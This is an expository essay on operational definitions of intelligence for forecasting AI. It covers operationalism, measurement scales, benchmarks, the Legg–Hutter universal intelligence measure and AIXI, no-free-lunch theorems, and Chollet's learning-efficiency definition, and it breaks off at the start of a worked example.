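# Operational definitions of intelligence for forecasting AI

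## What an operational definition of intelligence is

An operational definition states the observations or tests used to decide whether, or to what degree, something has a property. An operational definition of intelligence names a task, the conditions under which a person or machine attempts it, and the rule for turning the result into a verdict or a number. Psychologists have worked with such definitions since the early twentieth century. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) need them because a forecast is of little use if nobody can tell afterwards whether it came true.

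An operational definition of intelligence specifies in advance what observation would count as a machine being intelligent, such as a particular score on a particular exam, or a month of doing a particular job to a set standard. Suppose that, without such a definition, one forecaster predicts that machines will be "as intelligent as people" in 2030 and another predicts 2060. In 2030 a system appears that writes excellent software but cannot reliably plan a weekend trip. One forecaster points to the software, the other points to the trip, and both claim to be right. Studying the system further won't settle the dispute, because they already agree about what it can do.

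A common working definition of intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason and act across many kinds of task. It does not imply that this capacity has one natural unit. The definition describes what forecasters want to measure, but turning it into something two people can check requires further choices. Most of the arguments over those choices are older than AI.

### Defining a property by its test

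The idea that a concept needs a method of measurement comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, kept producing pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces his views to this problem and to Einstein's analysis of how to judge whether two distant events are simultaneous. In 1927 Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". He later admitted that this statement went too far when taken out of context.

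Taken strictly, Bridgman's doctrine makes every new method of measurement a new concept. Length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are different concepts, and Bridgman let physicists use one word for both only where the two methods overlap and give the same numbers. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would leave science with far too many concepts of length and temperature. Bridgman's caution is still good practice in forecasting AI. Forecasts of when AI will pass two different tests are predictions of different events, even if both are labeled "human-level AI", until somebody shows that the tests agree.

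Alan Turing did something similar for machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a closely related one, whether a machine exchanging typed messages with an interrogator can pass for a human. He didn't want to settle the original question by studying how people use the words, because that would amount to an opinion poll. The new question let him predict that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Anyone can see how to check this prediction, even if they think the test is a poor one for intelligence.

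An earlier, blunter operational definition comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a narrow starting point until further observation let psychologists extend it, though it sounds circular. He wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". He also warned against treating a test score as a summary of the whole mind, noting that the American army had competent surgeons who scored low on its intelligence tests.

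If a test defines a property, nobody can sensibly ask whether the test measures that property well, because the answer is yes by convention. An AI company could write a quiz, define intelligence as the score on it, and be correct by definition. Later psychologists avoided this problem by treating operational definitions as provisional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Uljana Feest interprets these definitions as partial and temporary specifications of which observations count as signs of the thing under study. Forecasters can use such a definition to settle a bet and still say that the bet was about the wrong thing.

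### The working definition, clause by clause

*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) recounts that Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence in 1986 and received two dozen definitions. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and many of them rely on one or two clauses of the working definition.

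Some definitions of intelligence require learning. The psychologist Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Dearborn called it the capacity to learn or profit by experience. The AI researcher Roger Schank spoke of "getting better over time". To test for learning, an examiner has to observe a system before and after some experience, because a single score can't show improvement.

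*Reasoning.* Lewis Terman's definition was "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Here the examiner needs problems whose answers the system cannot simply recall.

The AI researcher James Albus defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where an appropriate action is one that raises the probability of success. The psychologist David Wechsler included purposeful action and dealing effectively with the environment, alongside rational thought. The clause on acting distinguishes a system that can do a week's work from one that only gives sound advice about it. Forecasters leave consciousness out of their definitions, and this clause doesn't require inner awareness, although one definition in the collection, James Drever's, does.

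Some definitions of intelligence require success across many kinds of task. Hassan Masum and colleagues offered "doing well at a broad range of tasks" as an empirical definition, and David Fogel asked for behaviour that meets goals in a range of environments. Without this requirement, a chess program would count as intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else of interest.

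Legg and Hutter summarize the collection in one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. This definition explicitly includes action and breadth. They say learning and understanding are implicit, because an agent without them would fail in too many environments.

Gignac and Szodorai object that definitions of the "learn, reason, plan" sort list examples of mental abilities without identifying what the abilities have in common. This objection applies to the working definition too. They propose an abstract definition of artificial intelligence as the maximal capacity of an artificial system to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. Their operational definition replaces the goal with a task an examiner can set. It defines artificial intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete "a novel standardized task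 with veridical scoring" by the same means. "Standardized" means that every test-taker gets the same instructions and procedure. "Veridical scoring" means that the answers have objective criteria on which there is wide agreement. "Maximal" means the best a system can do, rather than what it usually does. For AI, measuring this depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test, because a weak harness can hide ability that the model has.

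The contested word in the pair is "novel". In Gignac and Szodorai's terms, a person who has practised the test questions shows achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. Because developers often train AI systems on material that also appears in the tests, the two researchers concluded in early 2024 that the evidence for artificial achievement was much better than the evidence for artificial intelligence. Their conclusion was about the systems of the time, but the distinction still applies. How much it matters depends on the forecast. It matters a great deal for predicting whether machines will solve problems that have defeated every expert, but not for predicting how much routine programming they will take over. The working definition is based on what systems achieve, and its learning clause covers novelty.

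### Scales, thermometers and the missing unit

Not all arithmetic on a test's numerical results is meaningful. The standard classification of measurement scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, a student of Boring's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains it in terms of which changes to the numbers would lose no information.

| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | Meaningful statement |
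|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Any relabelling that keeps the order | "A is harder than B" |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and shifting the zero | "Monday to Tuesday warmed as much as Tuesday to Wednesday" |
| Ratio | Kelvin, length in metres | Multiplying by a positive number | "A is twice as long as B" |

An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the two objects are at about 333 K and 303 K, so the first is about 10% hotter.

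At best, most intelligence test scores put test takers in order, without measuring how far apart they are. Opinion surveys have the same limitation, since nobody knows whether the distance from "neutral" to "agree" equals the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" (Larroulet Philippi 2021, *On Measurement Scales*). The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that people mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. Equal steps on a ruler have meaning because two equal rods laid end to end make a rod of double the length. Minds don't combine this way, and two systems that can each answer only the easy half of an exam can't answer all of it together. Each additional correct answer raises the number correct by the same amount, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the same increase in ability.

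An ordinal scale, which only ranks systems, is enough to resolve a forecast but not to project a trend. Suppose the best system on a test scores 10 one year and 20 the next, and the question is when some system will reach 40. If the scale is only ordinal, replacing every score with its logarithm loses no information. The threshold changes along with the scores, so a system crosses it on the same date and the question resolves the same way. But a straight line through the original scores reaches 40 after two more years, while a straight line through the logarithms reaches it after one. Unless equal differences in score represent equal differences in what the test measures, the scores give no reason to prefer either line. A forecaster who projects a trend therefore needs a scale with more structure than order, or should state the assumption used to choose a line.

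The history of temperature shows that people can make useful measurements without a theory that fixes the unit. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker used his own private standard, as quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book of that title by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang. Makers who wanted a common scale needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Experimenters found that water, which had seemed to boil at a fixed temperature, did not always do so. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. The boiling point stayed useful once people had specified the conditions, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, and Chang says that people "manufactured" such fixed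 points.

Meanwhile, scientists did not agree on what temperature was. According to lecture notes from NYU, Count Rumford thought in 1804 that it was the frequency at which molecules vibrate, John Herapath thought in 1820 that it was proportional to their velocity, and John Waterston thought in 1843 that it was proportional to their mass times velocity squared. If the speed of the molecules in a gas doubles, Herapath's temperature doubles while Waterston's quadruples. Both men would still have agreed about which of two samples of the same gas was hotter.

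Chang calls the process that got people past this problem epistemic iteration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people began with a rough ordering of things from hot to cold, built instruments that agreed with most of that ordering and corrected some of it, used the instruments to test theories, and used the theories to build better instruments. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not propose an absolute scale until 1848, a century and a half after Halley's complaint, but people used thermometers throughout that time.

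Intelligence has no single natural unit, meaning that nobody has found one that intelligence itself fixes. Ten points gained at one place on a scale therefore need not equal ten points gained at another, and "twice as intelligent" has no settled meaning. We can still order systems on a given test and resolve forecasts about them. The analogy with temperature is limited, because temperature turned out to be one quantity and intelligence may not be. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt describe concepts, such as poverty, that are too many-sided for a single metric to capture without loss. If intelligence is one of these, it will never have an equivalent of the Kelvin scale.

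### From single tests to measures across tasks

In AI the usual instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, ask what one learns when GPT-4 gets 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of academic subjects, and Claude gets 84. These are scores. To call them measurements one would have to know which property the questions tap, whether one number can describe it, how much of the gap is noise, and whether other questions from the same subjects would reverse the ranking. A column of mercury gives a score too, they point out, and people trust it because they understand how mercury responds to heat. (The history is less tidy: experimenters relied on thermometers, within limits, well before they had that understanding.)

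Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the property it is meant to measure. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl judged it by how well scores fit with everything else known about the property. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom is stricter, requiring that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. On his view, if general intelligence does not exist and there are only separate abilities, no test of it can be valid. A bet can still resolve clearly on a test that fails this condition, but it is a problem to use the result to draw conclusions about anything beyond the test, which is normally why people made the forecast.

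Single benchmarks serve forecasters badly for two reasons. One is saturation, when the best systems score so near the top that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. On a test of 100 questions with two faulty answer keys, a perfect system scores 98, and a merely good one might too. This is the same problem as Bridgman's broken gauge. The remedy is a new instrument for the higher range, but its scale then has to be linked to the old one. The potter Josiah Wedgwood faced this difficulty in the eighteenth century. His kilns ran so hot that mercury vaporised, so he measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, on a scale of his own that began at red heat. Because customers wanted Fahrenheit, he linked the two scales through the expansion of silver, which he could measure on part of each, and arrived at 21,877 °F for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell used ordinary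 workshop experience to show that some of Wedgwood's figures could not be right. Silver melts soon after it glows bright red, but Wedgwood's figures put its melting point far higher. A forecaster who links a new benchmark to a saturated one relies on the same kind of overlap and can go wrong in the same way.

The other reason is that a system, or a person, can master one test and little else. Gignac and Szodorai describe two college students who practised repeating strings of digits from memory. A typical adult can repeat about seven. After about 250 hours of practice, the students reached 68 and 82, and one of them later reached 106. Measured by digit span alone, their memory had improved tenfold, yet in other research, training on digits did not help people remember letters. A forecast tied to one benchmark can mislead in the same way, particularly once developers know which benchmark people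 are watching.

Some measures cover many tasks so that practice on one task, or a ceiling on one test, shifts the total only a little. A composite index combines the results of many tests into one number. It has some statistical support where scores on different tests rise and fall together, as they do among people. But someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can change which system ranks higher. If one system scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in running errands, and another scores 70 and 65, the first leads by 70 to 67.5 with equal weights, but the second leads by about 67 to 63 when errands count double.

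## The Legg–Hutter measure of success over all computable tasks

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure that covers every task a computer could set and weights the tasks by a single mathematical rule, to avoid choosing the weights by hand. Nobody can compute the measure, and the rule still contains a free choice, but the measure is useful to a forecaster because it shows exactly where the choice of weights enters any claim that one system is more generally intelligent than another.

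### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter start by summarizing intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and picks actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a number called the reward, and the agent replies with an action.

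The reward stands in for the goal because an examiner can't explain a task in words to every possible machine, just as a trainer can't explain one to a dog. The examiner instead rewards the right behaviour, and the agent has to work out what earns the reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which two coins are tossed repeatedly. Before each toss, the agent guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and it gets a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads four times in five, two heads come up 64 per cent of the time, and a good agent notices this and switches to guessing two.

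"Achieve" needs a definition too. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent is ahead by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later reward counts. This is usually set by a discount rate, but someone has to choose it. Legg and Hutter avoid that choice by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment itself determines how much early and late success is rewarded. An agent's value in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there, which is between 0 and 1.

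Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" of environments to be every computable environment, meaning every environment whose behaviour some computer program can work out. These environments can involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. For example, a very short program can give the odds of a fair coin toss, even though no program can predict the result. Legg and Hutter leave out incomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one, and they note that a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics.

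There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all carry the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones, arguing that people already treat a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

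To put a number on simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen general-purpose computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, since a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because nothing much shorter than the record reproduces it. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment's weight is 2^(−K), and the measure is

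Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up over all computable environments. In words, the score Υ (upsilon) is an agent's expected reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up. The weights together come to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity, however obvious. Deep Blue has a very high V in chess, but chess has little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue also fails at nearly everything else, so a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation would outscore it. The formula measures only an agent's performance, not its inner workings, so an impossibly large look-up table of prepared answers could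 score as high as a clever algorithm. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only how well a system works, but the AI researcher François Chollet objects to giving built-in answers the same credit as learning.

### A worked case with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist, with K values of 2, 5 and 9.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
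| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 9 | 1/512 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.231 | 0.180 |

B does better in two of the three environments, and its unweighted average is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for A. But A scores higher on the Legg–Hutter measure, 0.231 to 0.180, because the first environment has 8 times the weight of the second and 128 times the weight of the third. If A improved from 0.1 to a perfect 1 in the third environment, its score would rise by less than 0.002.

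The full measure also gives most of its weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet performance in environments with a K of 100 or less almost completely determines the score. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, too few to write the rules of chess in an ordinary programming language. A system that excelled at long, intricate problems but did poorly on tiny ones would score badly.

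The other weakness is that K depends on the choice of reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by means of a translation program of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. This result, the invariance theorem, is good enough for mathematicians who study the complexity of long strings, since a few hundred bits matter little when K is in the billions. But they matter a great deal when K is in the exponent of a weight. Suppose a different reference machine has a built-in instruction that makes the second environment easy to describe and lacks one that helped with the first, so that the two K values swap. The weights of the first and second environments become 1/32 and 1/4, and B now leads by 0.246 to 0.078, although neither agent has changed. Each K moved by three bits, which is a factor of eight in weight, and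 a translation program of 100 bits would allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

### Why every measure of generality needs a weighting

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, show that if we count every problem equally to avoid favouring some over others, every method gets the same score.

An examiner writes down three binary digits, shows the first two, and asks for the third. If all eight possible strings are equally likely and the first two digits are both 1, the string is equally likely to be 110 or 111, so any way of guessing the third digit is right half the time. The same is true if the examiner shows a thousand digits instead of two. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove the general version for classification, the task of attaching labels to items. With ten possible labels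 and every possible labeling weighted equally, every algorithm gets nine in ten of the unseen items wrong on average, whatever it learned from the items it saw. They point out that equal weighting is a strange premise, because it makes the sky as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even if it has been blue for a thousand years.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, extends the result to cross-validation. Researchers normally choose between learning methods by holding back some of the data, testing each method on it, and keeping the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, a researcher who kept the worst method would do equally well. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would act on this, and he does not recommend treating all problems as equally likely. He argues that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the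 problems it meets, so anyone who claims that one method is better needs to describe those problems.

Any measure of generality that distinguishes between a chess champion, a leading AI model and a coin flip must weight some problems more than others, even if its designers don't say so. A score that weighted every logically possible problem equally would give all three the same number.

Some unequal weightings still produce a tie. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when the problems in a finite set count equally, all methods that search for the best option tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which option gets which score in any problem in the set always gives a problem that is also in the set. Sets of real problems rarely have this property. For example, two delivery routes that differ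 by one turn usually have similar lengths, so a planner can improve a route step by step. Randomly shuffling the lengths among the routes would remove that regularity, but couriers don't face the shuffled problem. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people care about are unlikely to meet the condition.

Legg and Hutter reply similarly that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it does not weight environments equally. It is less clear how much a preference for simplicity helps. Lattimore and Hutter prove that with weights of this kind some algorithm does better than guessing, but the proof covers only the case where the algorithm has already seen all but a fixed number of the answers, and they call the result "extremely weak". A preference for simplicity also can't make up for bad data. In one of their examples, the label of a four-digit binary string is its first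 digit. A learner that has seen only the eight strings beginning with 0 will conclude that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong.

Wolpert objects that attempts to refute his theorems with Kolmogorov complexity assume one particular weighting and then show that some methods do better under it. He is right about the logic, but the evidence favours Legg and Hutter on whether the assumption is reasonable. Fewer than one binary string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs. Yet *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) observes that incompressible strings are extremely uncommon in the data people work with. A test that favours structured problems therefore resembles the world more than one that doesn't. This supports some preference for simplicity, but not 2^(−K) specifically, or any one reference machine.

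### Whether general intelligence exists

Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, whom Legg and Hutter cite, take the no-free-lunch theorems to show that general intelligence is impossible. But averaged over all possible problems, a physicist also does no better than a coin flip, and nobody concludes that physicists are no better than chance at solving problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the premise absurd for any real situation and says the conclusion that general learning is futile contradicts experience. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) restates the result as a count, in which every algorithm has a given level of error in the same number of possible situations, but this count gives no information about which situations will arise.

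More serious denials rest on facts about minds. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that human intelligence is specialised. According to Geeky Gadgets' *The AGI Debate That's Currently Dividing Google & Meta*, which summarises a video about the dispute, he says that people excel at what they evolved to do, such as recognising patterns and dealing with one another, but do poorly at precise calculation or sifting large amounts of data. He therefore finds the term "general intelligence" misleading even for people.

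Arithmetic supports part of this. A black-and-white picture of eight by eight pixels carries 64 bits, so there are 2⁶⁴ such pictures. Storing an arbitrary way of sorting them into two piles takes one bit per picture, or about 2.3 billion gigabytes. No brain holds that much, and almost all the possible sortings lack a pattern that would allow a shorter description. People can therefore learn only a tiny fraction of the visual tasks possible on a screen that small.

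Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replies that intelligence is general within practical limits and that people show it by adapting to very different domains. Chess and aircraft engineering are good examples, since our ancestors' survival depended on neither. In the same summary, he and LeCun both accept that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would not solve every problem and that limits on computing power and data force trade-offs. Their remaining dispute is largely about the word "general", which LeCun reserves for something no finite system can be and Hassabis uses for a breadth that people have and chess programs lack. The working definition requires success across many kinds of task, so it needs only Hassabis's sense, in which generality comes in degrees.

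The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. She argues that different cognitive capacities trade off against each other. Young children explore widely and learn a great deal, but can't be relied on to do simple tasks such as putting on their shoes. Adults pursue goals efficiently, but miss possibilities that a child would try. If she is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the child or the adult is more intelligent without specifying the task, and a single score reflects only the preferences of whoever set the weights. The same problem arises in comparing the two agents in the worked case.

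Unlike the theorems, Gopnik's claim can be checked against test results. If systems that do better on one kind of task usually do better on the others, a single score loses little information, but if they usually do worse, it hides most of what matters. Trade-offs in a human brain of fixed size don't necessarily apply to machines that can grow, although a developer with a fixed budget also faces trade-offs. Even if Gopnik is entirely right, a forecast about breadth is still meaningful, because a machine that learned, reasoned and acted at human level across most tasks would meet the working definition even if it used forty unrelated mechanisms.

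### AIXI and the choice of reference machine

The agent AIXI scores highest on the Legg–Hutter measure. Hutter defined AIXI some years before the measure, which he and Legg derived from a ranking of agents that he had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score follows from that design, so it isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

AIXI starts with all computable environments and gives each a prior probability of 2^(−K). After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the environments that predicted the observation and lower the probability of the rest. Before each action, it considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under its current probabilities. No other agent can score higher than AIXI on the Legg–Hutter measure, because the measure averages reward over the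 same environments with the same starting weights.

AIXI marks the top of the scale, but nobody can build it or test it, because K is incomputable. To find the K of something, one would have to run every short program and see which ones produce it. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can tell which ones. Someone who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that its K is at most 500, but in general can't prove that no shorter program exists. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were known, the calculation over all possible futures would be far too large to carry out.

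The measure's dependence on the reference machine is a deeper problem, because unlimited computing power would not remove it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares AIXI with a pure predictor that uses the same kind of weights. A poor choice of reference machine causes the predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it receives the right answer after every guess and corrects itself. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes. If its starting weights wrongly make an action look disastrous, it never takes that action and so never corrects the error.

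Leike and Hutter turn this into a construction they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, even a bad one, they choose a reference machine that gives a great deal of weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. While AIXI follows the policy, everything it observes fits this environment as well as it fits the normal ones, so it never gets evidence against it. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy unless it expects almost no reward for doing so. In one of their examples, the task is to predict binary digits and the policy gets one digit in three right, so AIXI does too, although random guessing would get half right on average.

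An AIXI built on a bad reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure built on a good one. A measure can also be designed to give an unmodified AIXI a low score, by putting 99 per cent of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. With a suitable choice of reference machine, any computable policy can score close to the maximum, including the policy of doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

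These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a rule that excludes them. One candidate rule requires that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can imitate each other with short translation programs. A dogmatic machine on which AIXI follows the prescribed policy as long as it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward can imitate an ordinary machine using ten extra bits. The translation in the other direction is longer, particularly when the policy is complicated, but someone must still decide which machine is the ordinary one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by calculating how likely each machine is to simulate the others and looking for a stable distribution, but none exists.

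Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever settling on the best actions, and it recommends methods such as Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, the agent randomly picks one of the environments it considers possible, with chances proportional to their probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. But an agent that tries everything will also try dangerous things. Exploration also changes only the agent, so the weights in the measure would still depend on the reference machine, and changing the machine would still reverse the ranking of agents A and B in the worked case.

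### Computable approximations, and why forecasters do not use the number

Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine, but they expected switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect on comparisons of highly capable agents. The contrived cases can't refute this, because it is a guess about what happens in practice. Testing it requires a version of the measure that a computer can run.

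One way to make the measure computable is to change how it defines simplicity. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests replacing 2^(−K) with the Speed Prior, a weighting by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that favours environments a computer can compute quickly over those with the shortest descriptions. This has some intuitive appeal, since few people would call a ten-line program simple if it took a century to finish.

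Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, approximated the measure more directly, by sampling environments at random. They generated programs as if by tossing coins, so each extra bit made a program half as likely and they didn't have to apply the weighting separately. Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces a random value. Each program read the agent's actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, to avoid programs that never stop. They also ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They called an agent's average reward its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

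They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per program, the agents ranked as experts would have predicted. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracked which action gave the highest average reward, three increasingly sophisticated versions of a standard learning method, and MC-AIXI, a scaled-down approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI lost its lead on shorter runs because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn. More planning before each action consistently raised its score, but a longer memory appeared to stop helping past some point.

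The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness altered details of the BF machine. They find this encouraging but call it one data point, since BF was the only reference machine they tried. The agents also differed widely in ability and already had an agreed order. Reproducing that order shows that the test isn't broken, but a forecaster needs a measure for cases where people disagree about the order.

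A prediction that Υ will pass some threshold by 2030 could never resolve, because nobody can compute Υ. Legg and Veness call the measure "not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly". A prediction about AIQ could resolve, but forecasters would probably learn little from it, because nothing ties success in the test's environments to success at writing software or running a laboratory. Almost 40 per cent of the sampled programs were ten symbols long or shorter, and by about thirty symbols many of the environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

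The measure also lacks a human score to use as a benchmark. Legg and Hutter concede that people might not score especially well, because so much of the brain serves the human senses. In a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which rewarded agents for tracking a pattern through a few states, people did no better than a basic learning algorithm. A forecaster who defined "human-level" by that result would have to conclude that machines reached it long ago.

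Legg and Veness mention another kind of reference machine, complex enough to resemble the real world, so that its likely environments would be the challenges agents are likely to meet. They set it aside as far too difficult to build. Forecasters who assemble a battery of exam questions, programming jobs and puzzles are trying to build a rough version by hand. Their battery doesn't cover every computable task, but its score can be calculated, and people can debate how important its tasks are.

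## Chollet's definition by learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) bases his definition of intelligence on his objection to the Legg–Hutter measure. He defines it as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet describes two ways to raise a system's score at a task without making it better at handling something new. Developers can build the solution in, as IBM's engineers did for Deep Blue, or supply more training data. For example, a program could store every situation it meets along with a good response, and treat each new situation like the nearest stored one. This program would hardly generalise, but it could master any video game, because the game produces unlimited data and developers could keep adding situations until one was always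 close enough.

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character at the first attempt. Champion-level skill is good evidence of intelligence in a human, who is not born knowing the game and cannot practise for 45,000 years, but it is much weaker evidence in a machine.

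Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task is the goal. A company that wants its accounts done, for example, needn't care how efficiently the software learned bookkeeping. He also doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence amounts to efficient learning alone, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

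### The formula and what nobody can compute

Chollet measures knowledge in bits, using the same Kolmogorov complexity as Legg and Hutter but writing it as H. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t as input, so it is small if t already contains most of the information in s. For each task, someone sets a skill threshold θ above which the task counts as solved, and Sol is the shortest program that reaches θ.

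The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. Each task has a weight ω for how much success at it matters, and Chollet calls these weights subjective. He favours tasks relevant to people and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it meets the task:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | start)] / H(Sol)

Here "start" means the system at that moment, including anything it gained from earlier training. Only relevant knowledge counts against a system, so knowing French law brings almost no penalty in a chess test.

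Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while training on the task, added up over the training steps:

E = Σ [H(Sol | system) − H(Sol | system, data)] / H(Sol)

If a fast learner learns everything in ten steps, further repetition adds nothing to its E, while all the steps count toward the E of a slow learner that needs a hundred.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the starting system and the training examples leave unexplained:

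GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, start) / H(Sol)

TrainSol is the shortest program that gets every training example right. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled False and 0.15 labeled True. The simple rule that only positive numbers are True fits both points but fails on the test point −0.1, which is labeled True. A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. Chollet concludes that a learner needs more than the shortest summary of past data to prepare for an uncertain future.

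The contribution of one task to a system's intelligence is then

ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)

where C is a curriculum, a particular sequence of training steps, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system solves the task. Intelligence is the average of these contributions over the scope.

Suppose three systems all solve the same task, which has a shortest solution of 1,000 bits.

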